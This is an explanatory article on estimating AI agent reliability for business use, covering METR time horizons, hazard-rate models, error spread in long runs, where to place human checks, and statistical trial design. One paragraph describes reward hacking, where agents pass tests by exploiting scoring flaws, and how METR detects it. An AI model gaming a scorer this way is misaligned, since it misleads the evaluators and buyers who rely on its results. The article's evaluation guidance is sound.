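METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. METR (2026) estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Its present set has about 230 tasks in total, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. The share of broken or wrongly scored tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If it were 2%, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured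 99% horizon would be zero.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* shows why this could happen: if each agent has a constant hazard rate, halving that rate doubles all its horizons. On a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, halving the hazard rate throughout a task would make every horizon about three times as long.

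But the 99% horizon can grow as fast as the 50% horizon and still be much shorter. If the hazard rate is constant, the 99% horizon has to double about six times to reach the current length of the 50% horizon. If *k* is 0.6, it has to double about ten times. At seven months per doubling, the pace METR first measured, that would take about three and a half years or six years, respectively. Faster progress would shorten both times in proportion.

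### What a buyer can do with a 50% horizon

METR warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, and that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Suppose a refund takes a clerk an hour and the refund agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Its success rate would be 95.8% with a constant hazard rate and 87.7% with *k* at 0.6. If a failure costs $200, the review threshold is 96.5%, so the shop should keep the reviewer either way. If a failure costs $100, the threshold is 92.2%, so the shop should drop the reviewer if the hazard rate is constant but keep the reviewer if *k* is 0.6.

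Both figures also depend on refunds being as easy for the agent as METR's software tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, which would cut a 16-hour horizon to between 10 and 24 minutes. An agent that operated the shop's order system this way would fail on most hour-long refunds. A 50% horizon can help a buyer decide which agents are worth a trial, but no formula can turn it into a guarantee of 99% reliability. The shop needs results from its own refunds to judge whether an agent is that reliable.

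## Check how errors spread in long runs

The step formula is accurate only if an agent that has made no mistakes so far is as reliable on its 100th step as on its first. Reliability may fall over a long run. For example, an agent that enters one payment wrongly while closing the accounts might change a stock figure to match it, then lose track of which figures it has changed. If earlier work makes later work harder, the formula overestimates the agent's reliability, and the shop may need to check the accounts partway through as well as at the end.

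A low success rate on long tasks doesn't show whether this is happening, because the extra steps alone would lower it.

### Compare the whole run with its parts

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two effects. Suppose a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it attempts them separately. If the long run adds no problem of its own, the agent should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about the long run is making the repairs harder.

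To use this method on a real task, a tester divides it into stages and writes a pass-or-fail test for each. The agent attempts each stage separately, with the earlier stages already done correctly. The tester multiplies the stage success rates together and compares the product with the agent's success rate on complete, uninterrupted runs. The agent faces the same stages both times, so the harder steps that longer tasks often contain can't distort the comparison.

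Peng and colleagues measure the gap as

ln(expected success rate / observed success rate)

which is about 1.4 in the example. A value of zero means that the parts predict the whole. A negative value means that the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it noticed and repaired some of its own mistakes along the way.

A positive gap can have several causes. The agent may have damaged files that it needed later, or a long record of earlier actions may have distracted it. The prepared starting points may also have made the stages too easy, for example by containing clues about the next step that the agent would normally have to work out. The tester can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as clearing the agent's record of the conversation but leaving its files alone.

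The comparison also takes many runs. By Peng and colleagues' approximate planning formula, 20 attempts at each repair and 20 complete runs would leave the ratio of expected to observed success anywhere between about 1 and 16. With 100 of each, the range would narrow to about 2 to 8, which is enough to show a real problem but not how large it is.

### Clean starts and inherited mistakes

ChainSWE, a test by Jin and colleagues that Peng and colleagues describe, comes closest to making this comparison on real software. It contains 304 bugs from 54 software projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one with correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to work on top of their own earlier changes.

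Inherited mistakes therefore matter a great deal, but they don't explain all the later failures. Of the 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when starting from correct code. The other 345, slightly more than half, were on bugs that the systems had also failed to fix from correct code. Some of the 318 were probably due to chance, because an agent that fixes a bug 70% of the time will fail on it 30% of the time even without inherited mistakes.

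SWE-Milestone, another coding test that Peng and colleagues discuss, shows a larger gap. It has 98 milestones from seven software projects. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted each milestone separately, but the best score was 38% when they worked through a project continuously.

Much of that gap could come from blocking, where one failure makes later success impossible. If the scores are shares of milestones completed, an agent that is 80% reliable on each milestone would complete 80% of them if none depended on another. If each milestone required all the earlier ones, the same agent would complete only 27% on average in a project with 14 milestones, the average number. The best score lies between the two.

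Blocking is a less convincing explanation for one agent's results on a single project, where its score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. By the same calculation, blocking would need an unbroken chain of about 64 milestones to cause that drop, and the whole test has only 98.

Everyday office work shows a similar pattern. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested leading models on 32 projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later stages used decisions, figures and files from earlier ones, and a run could last thousands of steps. The best model completed 31.5% of subtasks with minimal supporting software and 38.5% with a more capable setup, but no agent completed a whole project.

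We can learn little about how errors spread from the absence of completed projects, because an agent that gets 38.5% of subtasks right would complete a five-part project less than 1% of the time even if the parts were independent. More usefully, Chua also gave agents some of the subtasks separately, with the same scoring, and found that they did substantially worse on those subtasks inside a complete project. Some of this drop may be blocking too, since an agent that receives a wrong total from an earlier stage can do everything right afterward and still produce a wrong answer.

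Two other coding experiments show that a long history isn't always the main problem. *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) had six combinations of model and supporting software take over existing projects and work out the current requirements from past conversations. They fully delivered the requested change in only 4.95% of cases. Giving them the correct requirements raised the figure to 8.11%, so they would have failed on most of these jobs even if they had understood the history perfectly. Most of their code still ran and left existing features working, but only 9% passed the tests for the new change.

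In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Titov (2026) had agents solve 700 coding tasks in several successive steps. This roughly doubled the cost but made no consistent difference to the success rate. Dividing the same work into more turns therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent less reliable.

### Does success fall faster than the formula predicts?

*Beyond pass@1* concludes that it does. The study ran 10 open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task in each of two agent setups, for a total of 23,392 runs. The study's averages give little support to that conclusion.

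It treats medium tasks as about twice as long as short ones, and long tasks as about four times as long. The predicted success rates are therefore the square and the fourth power of the success rate on short tasks:

| Time a person would need | Actual success rate | Predicted from the average | Predicted for each model, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | | |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% |
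| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 33.9% | 45.6% |

The last column is the fairer test because the formula applies to one agent at a time, and raising an average to the fourth power underestimates how often the strong models succeed. Even by this test, the models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They also did no worse on tasks of more than two hours, where they succeeded 52.1% of the time.

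Eight of the 10 models did better than predicted on long tasks. The exceptions were Qwen3 30B, which fell about 11 percentage points short, and GLM-4.5 Air, which fell short by only about two. The evidence for faster decay is stronger on medium tasks, where six of the 10 models did worse than predicted, though one of them by only a fraction of a point.

The result also depends on how the study measures length. In human working time, the long tasks are at least six times as long as the short ones, not four. Applying the formula to each model and averaging the results would then give a predicted success rate of about 36% or less, putting the actual 50.5% even further above the prediction. But human time is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight agent actions, while software tasks of the same length need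 15 to 25. With partial credit for unfinished work, average scores on software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but scores on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

To support its conclusion, the study also cites the share of runs that ended before the agent completed its first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, that share rose from 1% in short runs to 25% in very long ones. The study takes this as a sign that agents persist in their errors. But an agent on its first subtask has few earlier mistakes to build on, so a simpler explanation is that the longer tasks began with harder work.

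### What happens after the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the individual steps of 2,518 agent runs rather than inferring what went wrong from success rates. The runs came from several families of models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, and covered software repairs, computer tasks in a text terminal, and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run and, for the software and terminal tasks, labeled every step as right or wrong.

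After the first mistake, the agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Wrong steps also tended to come together:

| | Software repairs | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

Some of this 11- to 14-fold difference could come from the mix of runs rather than from one mistake causing the next. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong in 95 runs out of 100 and 50% wrong in the other five, because those tasks are too hard for it, and that no mistake affects the next step. The next step would still be wrong about 37% of the time after a wrong step and 2% of the time after a right one, because most wrong steps come from those five runs.

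To show that mistakes cause more mistakes, a researcher has to vary the errors in the history and nothing else. Sinha and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. As Peng and colleagues describe the experiment, models had to keep a running record up to date, and the researchers varied how many errors appeared in the models' earlier answers. They kept the format of the history the same and tested accuracy at the same point in the task, so the amount of earlier work didn't change. The models were more accurate when the earlier answers contained fewer errors, so the errors themselves must have made the difference.

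Recovery seems to depend on whether something in the agent's surroundings reveals the mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' study, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, but they often recovered because a failing test or error message exposed the problem later. Agents on the computer tasks usually noticed that something was wrong but had less help finding a fix. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistakes only about one time in seven.

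An agent closing a shop's accounts already gets some of this feedback. If it enters a payment twice, the books won't match the bank balance, and the agent has a chance to find out why. But if it records a repair bill as advertising, every total still matches and nothing prompts it to look again.

Errors after the first affect the failure cost more than the success rate. Once an uncorrected mistake in the accounts has made a run fail, ten more don't change the success rate, but someone has to find and fix them all. Later errors lower the success rate only if they stop the agent from recovering from an earlier one.

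Clusters of errors also change what a supplier's step accuracy means. Suppose the accounts agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and a wrong step is followed by another 58% of the time, as in the computer tasks. Its wrong steps come in groups of 2.4 on average, so it goes from right to wrong on fewer than 1% of steps. It gets through 100 steps without a mistake about 65% of the time, compared with 37% if its errors were independent. The shop should therefore ask how often the agent makes a mistake when all its earlier steps were right.

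### Does the risk rise during a run?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports that the hazard rate rises as a run goes on. It analyzed 10,664 runs by nine models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances. In the longer runs, the models got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third.

That fall could happen even if the hazard rate stayed constant. The hazard rate is the chance of a first failure, whereas step accuracy appears to include all the steps after that failure. Suppose an agent has a constant 3% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets everything wrong from then on. Over a 30-step run, its average accuracy would fall from 85% in the first ten steps to 46% in the last ten.

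The study's results on another task are better evidence that the risk of failure rises during a run. Models had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each item to learn which one came next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of eight-step chains. At a constant hazard rate, it would have succeeded on 76% of 16-step chains, but it succeeded on 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, when a constant rate would have given 45%. These are older models. The percentages appear to come from about 15 runs each, but luck is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

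A longer conversation may not be the cause. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, point out that people often confuse the number of steps in a task with the amount of text a model can handle at once. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tried to separate the two by giving models all the operations in one message, and success fell with the number of steps at about the same rate. It fell faster when the models were given a shortened history. But shortening the history also removed some of the models' own earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't prove that a long history is harmless.

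### How the average risk can fall while every run gets riskier

The Weibull fits to METR's results give a hazard rate that falls as tasks get longer. The error rate can still rise during a run if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 jobs, half of them easy and half nearly impossible for it. The risk rises every hour in both groups:

| Hour of work | Hazard rate, easy jobs | Hazard rate, hard jobs | Hazard rate, all jobs still on track |
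|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% | 31% |
| 2 | 4% | 70% | 23% |
| 3 | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| 4 | 8% | 90% | 10% |

In the first hour, 300 hard jobs and ten easy ones fail. By the fourth hour, nearly all the jobs still on track are easy, so the average hazard rate has fallen by two-thirds, even though every remaining job is riskier than when it began. The overall success rate is 69% on one-hour jobs and 41% on four-hour jobs. If the hazard rate had stayed at its first-hour level of 31%, the success rate on four-hour jobs would be 23%.

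Real tasks can differ this much. METR normally runs each task six times. A model with a 50% chance of success on every task would get six identical results on only about one task in 32. GPT-5 got identical results on about two thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon, solving about one third every time and failing about one third every time.

Task difficulty can also make the hazard rate appear to fall, even without a mixture of easy and impossible jobs. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between two and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI, so an agent might succeed on 90% of both three-minute and 30-minute tasks. Its hazard rate per minute would be ten times lower on the longer tasks, but this wouldn't mean that the agent became more reliable as it worked.

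Neither example proves that the hazard rate rises within real runs. To find out, the shop would need to record when the first mistake happens in repeated runs of the same job.

### Where to put a check

If the agent's results vary because some jobs are beyond it, the best time to check is before the run starts. Suppose the shop has 90 jobs that divide the way GPT-5's tasks did, and the agent gets 45 of them right. If a clerk could recognize the 30 impossible jobs from past results and do them herself, the agent would get 45 of the remaining 60 right, raising its success rate from 50% to 75%. If she checked an impossible job only halfway through, the agent's work up to that point would already be wasted.

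If jobs are equally difficult and the risk stays constant during a run, the shop should space its checks evenly. How far apart they should be depends on how quickly mistakes become more expensive. Let *g* be the extra cleanup cost for each step that passes before someone finds a mistake. With a check every *m* steps, the average cost per step is approximately

*r*/*m* + (1 − *s*) × *g* × *m*/2

where *r* is the review cost and *s* is the step reliability. The first part is the cost of checking, and the rest is the extra cleanup, because a mistake goes unnoticed for an average of half the distance between checks. The total is lowest when

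*m* = √(2*r* / ((1 − *s*)*g*))

For the accounts, suppose a check costs $5, the agent makes a new mistake on 1% of steps, and the cost of cleaning up a mistake grows by $1 a step. The shop should check about every 32 steps, or three times in a 100-step run. Checks and cleanup together would cost about $32 a run, compared with $55 if the shop checked only at the end or every ten steps. If later work depends more heavily on earlier figures and the cleanup cost grows by $4 a step, the shop should check twice as often. The formula assumes that each check finds every mistake, so the shop would have to allow for any that its reviewer misses.

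Checks should be closer together toward the end of a run if the risk rises as the run goes on, and toward the start if the risk falls. A shop that doesn't know which pattern it has can start by spacing the checks evenly and recording where the clerk finds new mistakes, leaving out those that follow from an earlier one.

It also helps to check anything that many later steps will use, such as the opening balances or the agent's interpretation of a tax rule. An error there can carry through to everything that follows, while a wrong description on one invoice may affect nothing else. Rahman and colleagues found that the first mistake was most often in reasoning or planning (46% of the runs that went wrong), so a clerk could read the plan before the agent changes any records.

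When she finds a mistake late in a run, she should look for an earlier cause before correcting it. In the software and computer tasks, 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run were new, but only 39% in the last third were. The rest followed from the agent's earlier mistakes. If she corrects a stock figure but leaves the wrong payment that produced it, the agent may change the figure back.

An early check can't replace a final one, however. In about 43% of the failed runs, problems built up gradually, with no single turning point. The final check should compare the accounts with the bank statements and invoices instead of relying on the agent's last few actions. The last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed runs on the software and computer tasks.

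## See what success rates agents reach now

To use these formulas, a shop needs a rough idea of how often agents succeed. It could easily pick a misleading figure, because success rates vary with the kind of work and testers define success quite differently. In November 2026, OpenAI's results for its own researchers' agents ranged from 25% on one kind of work to 79% on another.

### METR's time horizons

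METR's 50% horizons are the best-known measurements. The one for OpenAI's o3 appears in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and those for the two Claude models in a post by a METR employee, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | When METR added it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
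| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

The horizon grew from two hours to 12 in ten months, doubling about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same pace for METR's original chart. If that pace has held since February, the leading model's 50% horizon is now about 68 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which the same growth would raise to about 30 to 370 hours.

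The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long those tasks take people. In February, METR (2026) reported that leading models had nearly saturated its tasks, meaning they succeeded on so many that the results could barely distinguish one strong model from a stronger one. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Known errors could make the horizon estimates too long or too short. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for uncertainty about human working times could cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. The same uncertainty probably makes the 80% horizons too short. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time is much less uncertain and changed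 by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results. According to Newsroom America, the update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Progress was still exponential on some tasks, mainly those whose answers a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

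The newest models follow the same pattern. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based the first judgment mostly on one task, which involved training a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

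A company's records of its own work are closer to what a buyer wants to know, because somebody needed the tasks done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, without human help, the company's agents finished 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The average covers very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Agents failed on 75% of complex programming jobs for inference, which means running a finished model.

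Whether 46% is good enough depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose a three-hour task costs $300 in a researcher's time if she does it herself, or $20 in fees if an agent attempts it. If she can see at once that the agent has failed and then does the work herself, delegating costs an average of $182 at a 46% success rate, and it saves money at any rate above about 7%. If she can't see the failure and loses 30 hours of work, worth $3,000, the agent needs a success rate of about 91% to break even.

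The fees may also be far higher than $20. Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up coding-agent bills of up to $23,000 a day. A shop that spends a few dollars may not get the same results.

Researchers changed what they delegated over the months when the success rate rose from 23% to 46%, so the rise doesn't mean that agents became twice as good. Even if agents' success rates had stayed at 60% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones, the average would have doubled if the share of easy tasks had risen from 18% to 69%. A shift that large seems unlikely, and researchers could instead have delegated harder work as they came to trust the agents. In that case, the agents improved by more than the figures show.

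A success rate can also include tasks that agents completed with human help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes earlier OpenAI figures, published in September, in which more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If agents had succeeded on 60% of all tasks in that range, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. A company deciding whether to run agents unsupervised needs the lower figure.

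The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI's September success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and the other 20 are uncertain, the chart would show 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. For a business, the uncertain cases are likely to be worse than average, since some may be silent failures.

### How far benchmarks run ahead of real work

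OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap by comparing 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's tests would predict for the same models.

METR hasn't measured every model, so Naam estimated the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which Naam took from the Gemini 4 documentation. For the best model available on September 1, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

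Anyone who had planned around the 26.7-hour figure would have expected far too much, and it looks too high even as a prediction of METR's own results. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February. If that had doubled every four months, it would have reached about four hours by September, some 20 times OpenAI's internal horizon.

Naam answers three objections. The first is that the ECI may be the wrong index. Small errors in the index matter because horizons grow exponentially, so each error multiplies the result. But the index would have to be off by five doublings, or 20 months of progress at METR's pace, to explain the whole gap. An error that large is hard to believe, though a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

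Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain some of the 133, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company, but not the 33, which compares OpenAI's models with predictions for those same models. Outsiders also can't check how far ahead Anthropic is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company's use of AI, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could help its competitors.

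The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Nobody could complete some real requests, because a file is missing or the request rests on a mistaken idea, whereas METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible and the agent has a constant hazard rate on the rest. Its 50% horizon falls by less than a quarter, but its 80% horizon falls by almost three quarters, because the impossible tasks account for most of the failures that an 80% success rate allows. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

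OpenAI's two figures fit this explanation fairly well. An agent with a constant hazard rate that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should have an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, but Naam's figures imply 12 minutes. Both figures fit if about 17% of tasks fail regardless of length and the agent has a half-life of three and a half hours on the rest. Its 80% horizon on those remaining tasks would be 68 minutes, and Naam's ratio of 33 would shrink to about six. Two figures can't prove this, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can always fit them. The 17% could also be kinds of work the agent does badly rather than impossible requests.

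A business can't simply leave such tasks out of its own calculation. Customers will ask for refunds on orders the shop can't find, and the agent has to handle these requests somehow. Passing them to a clerk costs little, but if the agent invents an answer, that is an ordinary failure and belongs in the success rate.

METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently for their tasks. METR times skilled people who are new to the work, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelancer. OpenAI uses the times of researchers, who usually know their own projects. If a newcomer needs two hours for something an insider does in 30 minutes, the job is four times as long on METR's scale, even though it is equally hard for the agent.

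How tasks are selected could bias the comparison in either direction. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can score, which favors the agents. Researchers choose which jobs to delegate and may keep for themselves the ones they expect an agent to get wrong, which would make OpenAI's figures overstate how well agents do on research work as a whole.

The evidence supports Naam's main claim that METR's horizons overstate what agents finish in real work. The factor of 33 is much less certain, because impossible tasks and differences in human timing could each explain much of it. But a company that expected METR's horizons to hold for its own work would probably still overestimate the length of tasks its agents can finish several-fold.

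Naam also argues that agents are improving more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, and OpenAI's figures suggest the same. If the hazard rate is constant, a rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% means that the half-life nearly doubled. That took more than half a year, while METR's horizons double in about four months. This comparison is also uncertain because the researchers' choice of tasks changed over time.

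### When passing the tests isn't enough

Part of the gap comes from automatic scoring. A scoring program can run an agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones, but it usually can't measure whether the code is easy to maintain, follows the project's conventions or solves the problem the customer had in mind.

SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software problems, counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. Maintainers of such projects rejected half of the passing fixes they reviewed, for poor quality or for breaking conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. An agent whose fixes pass the tests 80% of the time might therefore produce acceptable work only 40% of the time. METR similarly found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

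Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so the agent's 50% should be compared with the share of human fixes they would accept. If maintainers would accept only 70% of human fixes that pass the same tests, the agent's result is less alarming, because it trails people by 20 percentage points.

Among changes that pass the tests, the cost of the unacceptable half matters more than its size. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 40 are acceptable, 40 pass the tests but aren't acceptable, and 20 fail. Each failed change costs $200, which adds $40 to the average cost of a change. The 40 that pass but aren't acceptable add another $6 if they only need tidying up at $15 each, but $80 if they contain hidden faults that cost as much as a failed change.

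Some agents pass tests by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with software and keyword searches, then has several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. A buyer should ask whether a supplier has done the same, because without such a check a high score may partly reflect reward hacking.

### Research judgment and office work

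Results are weaker where only a person can judge the work. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, a job its own staff do. The staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents are improving even so. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". But these models reached the bar without producing a design that anyone wanted to use, so a success rate depends heavily on the standard. A manager who asks for one should first decide whether success means passable work or work the business would use.

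Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a more direct test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores, so even the best general score didn't mean a model could do Epoch's work.

An agent's work can be useful even when it falls short of an employee's standard. A draft that needs an hour of correction may still save a day of writing, so a buyer can learn more from Epoch's result about unsupervised runs than about reviewed ones. The result also comes from a single research organization, whose work may require more judgment than most office jobs.

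Agents also struggle with more routine office work when the jobs are long, as the unfinished projects in HandsOffBench showed. METR found that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but from different starting points, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent could therefore have a horizon of days for programming but minutes for other work that people find no harder.

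### Choose a starting figure and adjust it

For a job that takes a few hours, a rate from real work, such as OpenAI's 46%, is a better starting point than METR's horizons. It is still a rate for AI research at a company that builds agents. A shop can ask how its own work differs and which way each difference is likely to move the result:

| Difference from the published test | The shop's success rate is likely to be |
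|---|---|
| A person, and not only a program, must accept the result | lower |
| The job depends on things that nobody has written down | lower |
| Nobody will be there to step in | lower |
| The shop can spend much less on each run | lower |
| The same few kinds of task come up every day | higher |
| The shop can keep unsuitable cases away from the agent | higher |
| The agent uses a newer model | higher |

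The published figure may already account for some of these. OpenAI's 46% excludes human help, for example, so the shop shouldn't lower it again for that reason.

The same agent's success rate can need adjusting up for one job and down for another. Refunds are short and repetitive, and the shop can correct its instructions whenever it finds a common mistake, so figures from research tasks are probably too low for them. Closing the accounts takes longer and depends on what the bookkeeper remembers about last year's disputed invoices, so METR's results would be too high for that job, even for an agent with a long time horizon.

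The published rates are all far below the 96.5% that the refund agent needs to run without review if a failure costs $200 and a review costs $5. An agent that succeeds 79% of the time would have to fail six times less often, and one that succeeds 46% of the time would have to fail 15 times less often. Both would still be cheaper than the clerk if she reviewed their work, since at those prices a reviewed agent needs a success rate of only 32%.

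A shop can also estimate how long it might have to wait. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent that completes 46% of its tasks needs a half-life about 22 times as long to complete 96.5%. That would take about a year and a half if the half-life doubles every four months, or three years if it doubles every eight. But if 17% of the shop's tasks fail whatever their length, no increase in the half-life will get the agent to 96.5%, and the shop will have to find those tasks and give them to someone else.

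## Test whether the agent clears the threshold

The shop can't tell from published figures whether its own agent gets more than 96.5% of refunds right, so it has to run a trial. Suppose it tries the agent on 200 refunds and finds four failures. That is a 98% success rate, but an agent that was right exactly 96.5% of the time would do at least as well in about one trial in six.

### Run the trial

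The test cases should be a random sample of customers' real refund requests, including the untidy ones. The shop should leave out any requests it used to write the agent's instructions, because the agent will probably do better on those than on new ones.

Before the first run, the shop writes down what counts as a failure. For example, it decides whether to count a refund that is $2 short, or a correct refund with a rude message. Anyone who decides this after seeing the results will be tempted to excuse the agent. The shop should count escalations separately. If the agent passes 100 of 1,000 refunds to the clerk and gets 18 of the other 900 wrong, its success rate on the work it did alone is 98%.

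The shop also needs correct answers to mark the agent against. The clerk got 2% of her refunds wrong, so a perfect agent would score only 98% against her records. Published tests can have far more errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Whenever the agent disagrees with the shop's records, someone should work out the correct answer afresh.

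The agent then handles the cases in a copy of the shop's order and payment systems. Nobody corrects it, rewords a request or restarts a run that went badly. Afterward, a checker compares the final payments, orders and messages with the right answers.

The last step is to calculate the lower confidence bound, which is roughly the lowest success rate that still fits the results. At 95% confidence, this bound will exceed the agent's true success rate in at most one trial in 20. The agent passes if the bound is above the threshold. With four failures in 200 refunds, the bound is 95.5%, which is too low to pass. With 20 failures in 1,000, the success rate is still 98%, but the bound rises to 97.1% and the agent passes.

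### Count the clean runs

The calculation is simplest when nothing goes wrong. An agent with success rate *p* has a chance of *p*^*n* of getting through *n* cases without a failure. That chance falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln *p* ≈ 3 / (1 − *p*)

After *n* clean runs, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons. For example, a new operation that has gone well for 30 patients might still harm one patient in ten.

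Each failure raises the number of cases that the shop needs:

| Success rate to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 85 | 135 | 180 |
| 99% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

The shop must decide how many refunds to include before the test starts. If it keeps adding refunds until the results look good enough, an agent below the threshold gets many chances to pass by luck.

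A clean record also depends on how hard someone looked for failures, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out about drug trials. If the checker finds only 80% of failures, the shop needs about 375 apparently clean runs, rather than 300, to show 99% reliability.

### How far would a self-driving car have to drive?

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a threshold too high to test. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND, used the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the no-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do that. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the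 fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take about 500 years.

Less serious failures are easier to test for because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving them before release. They recommended pilot studies, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

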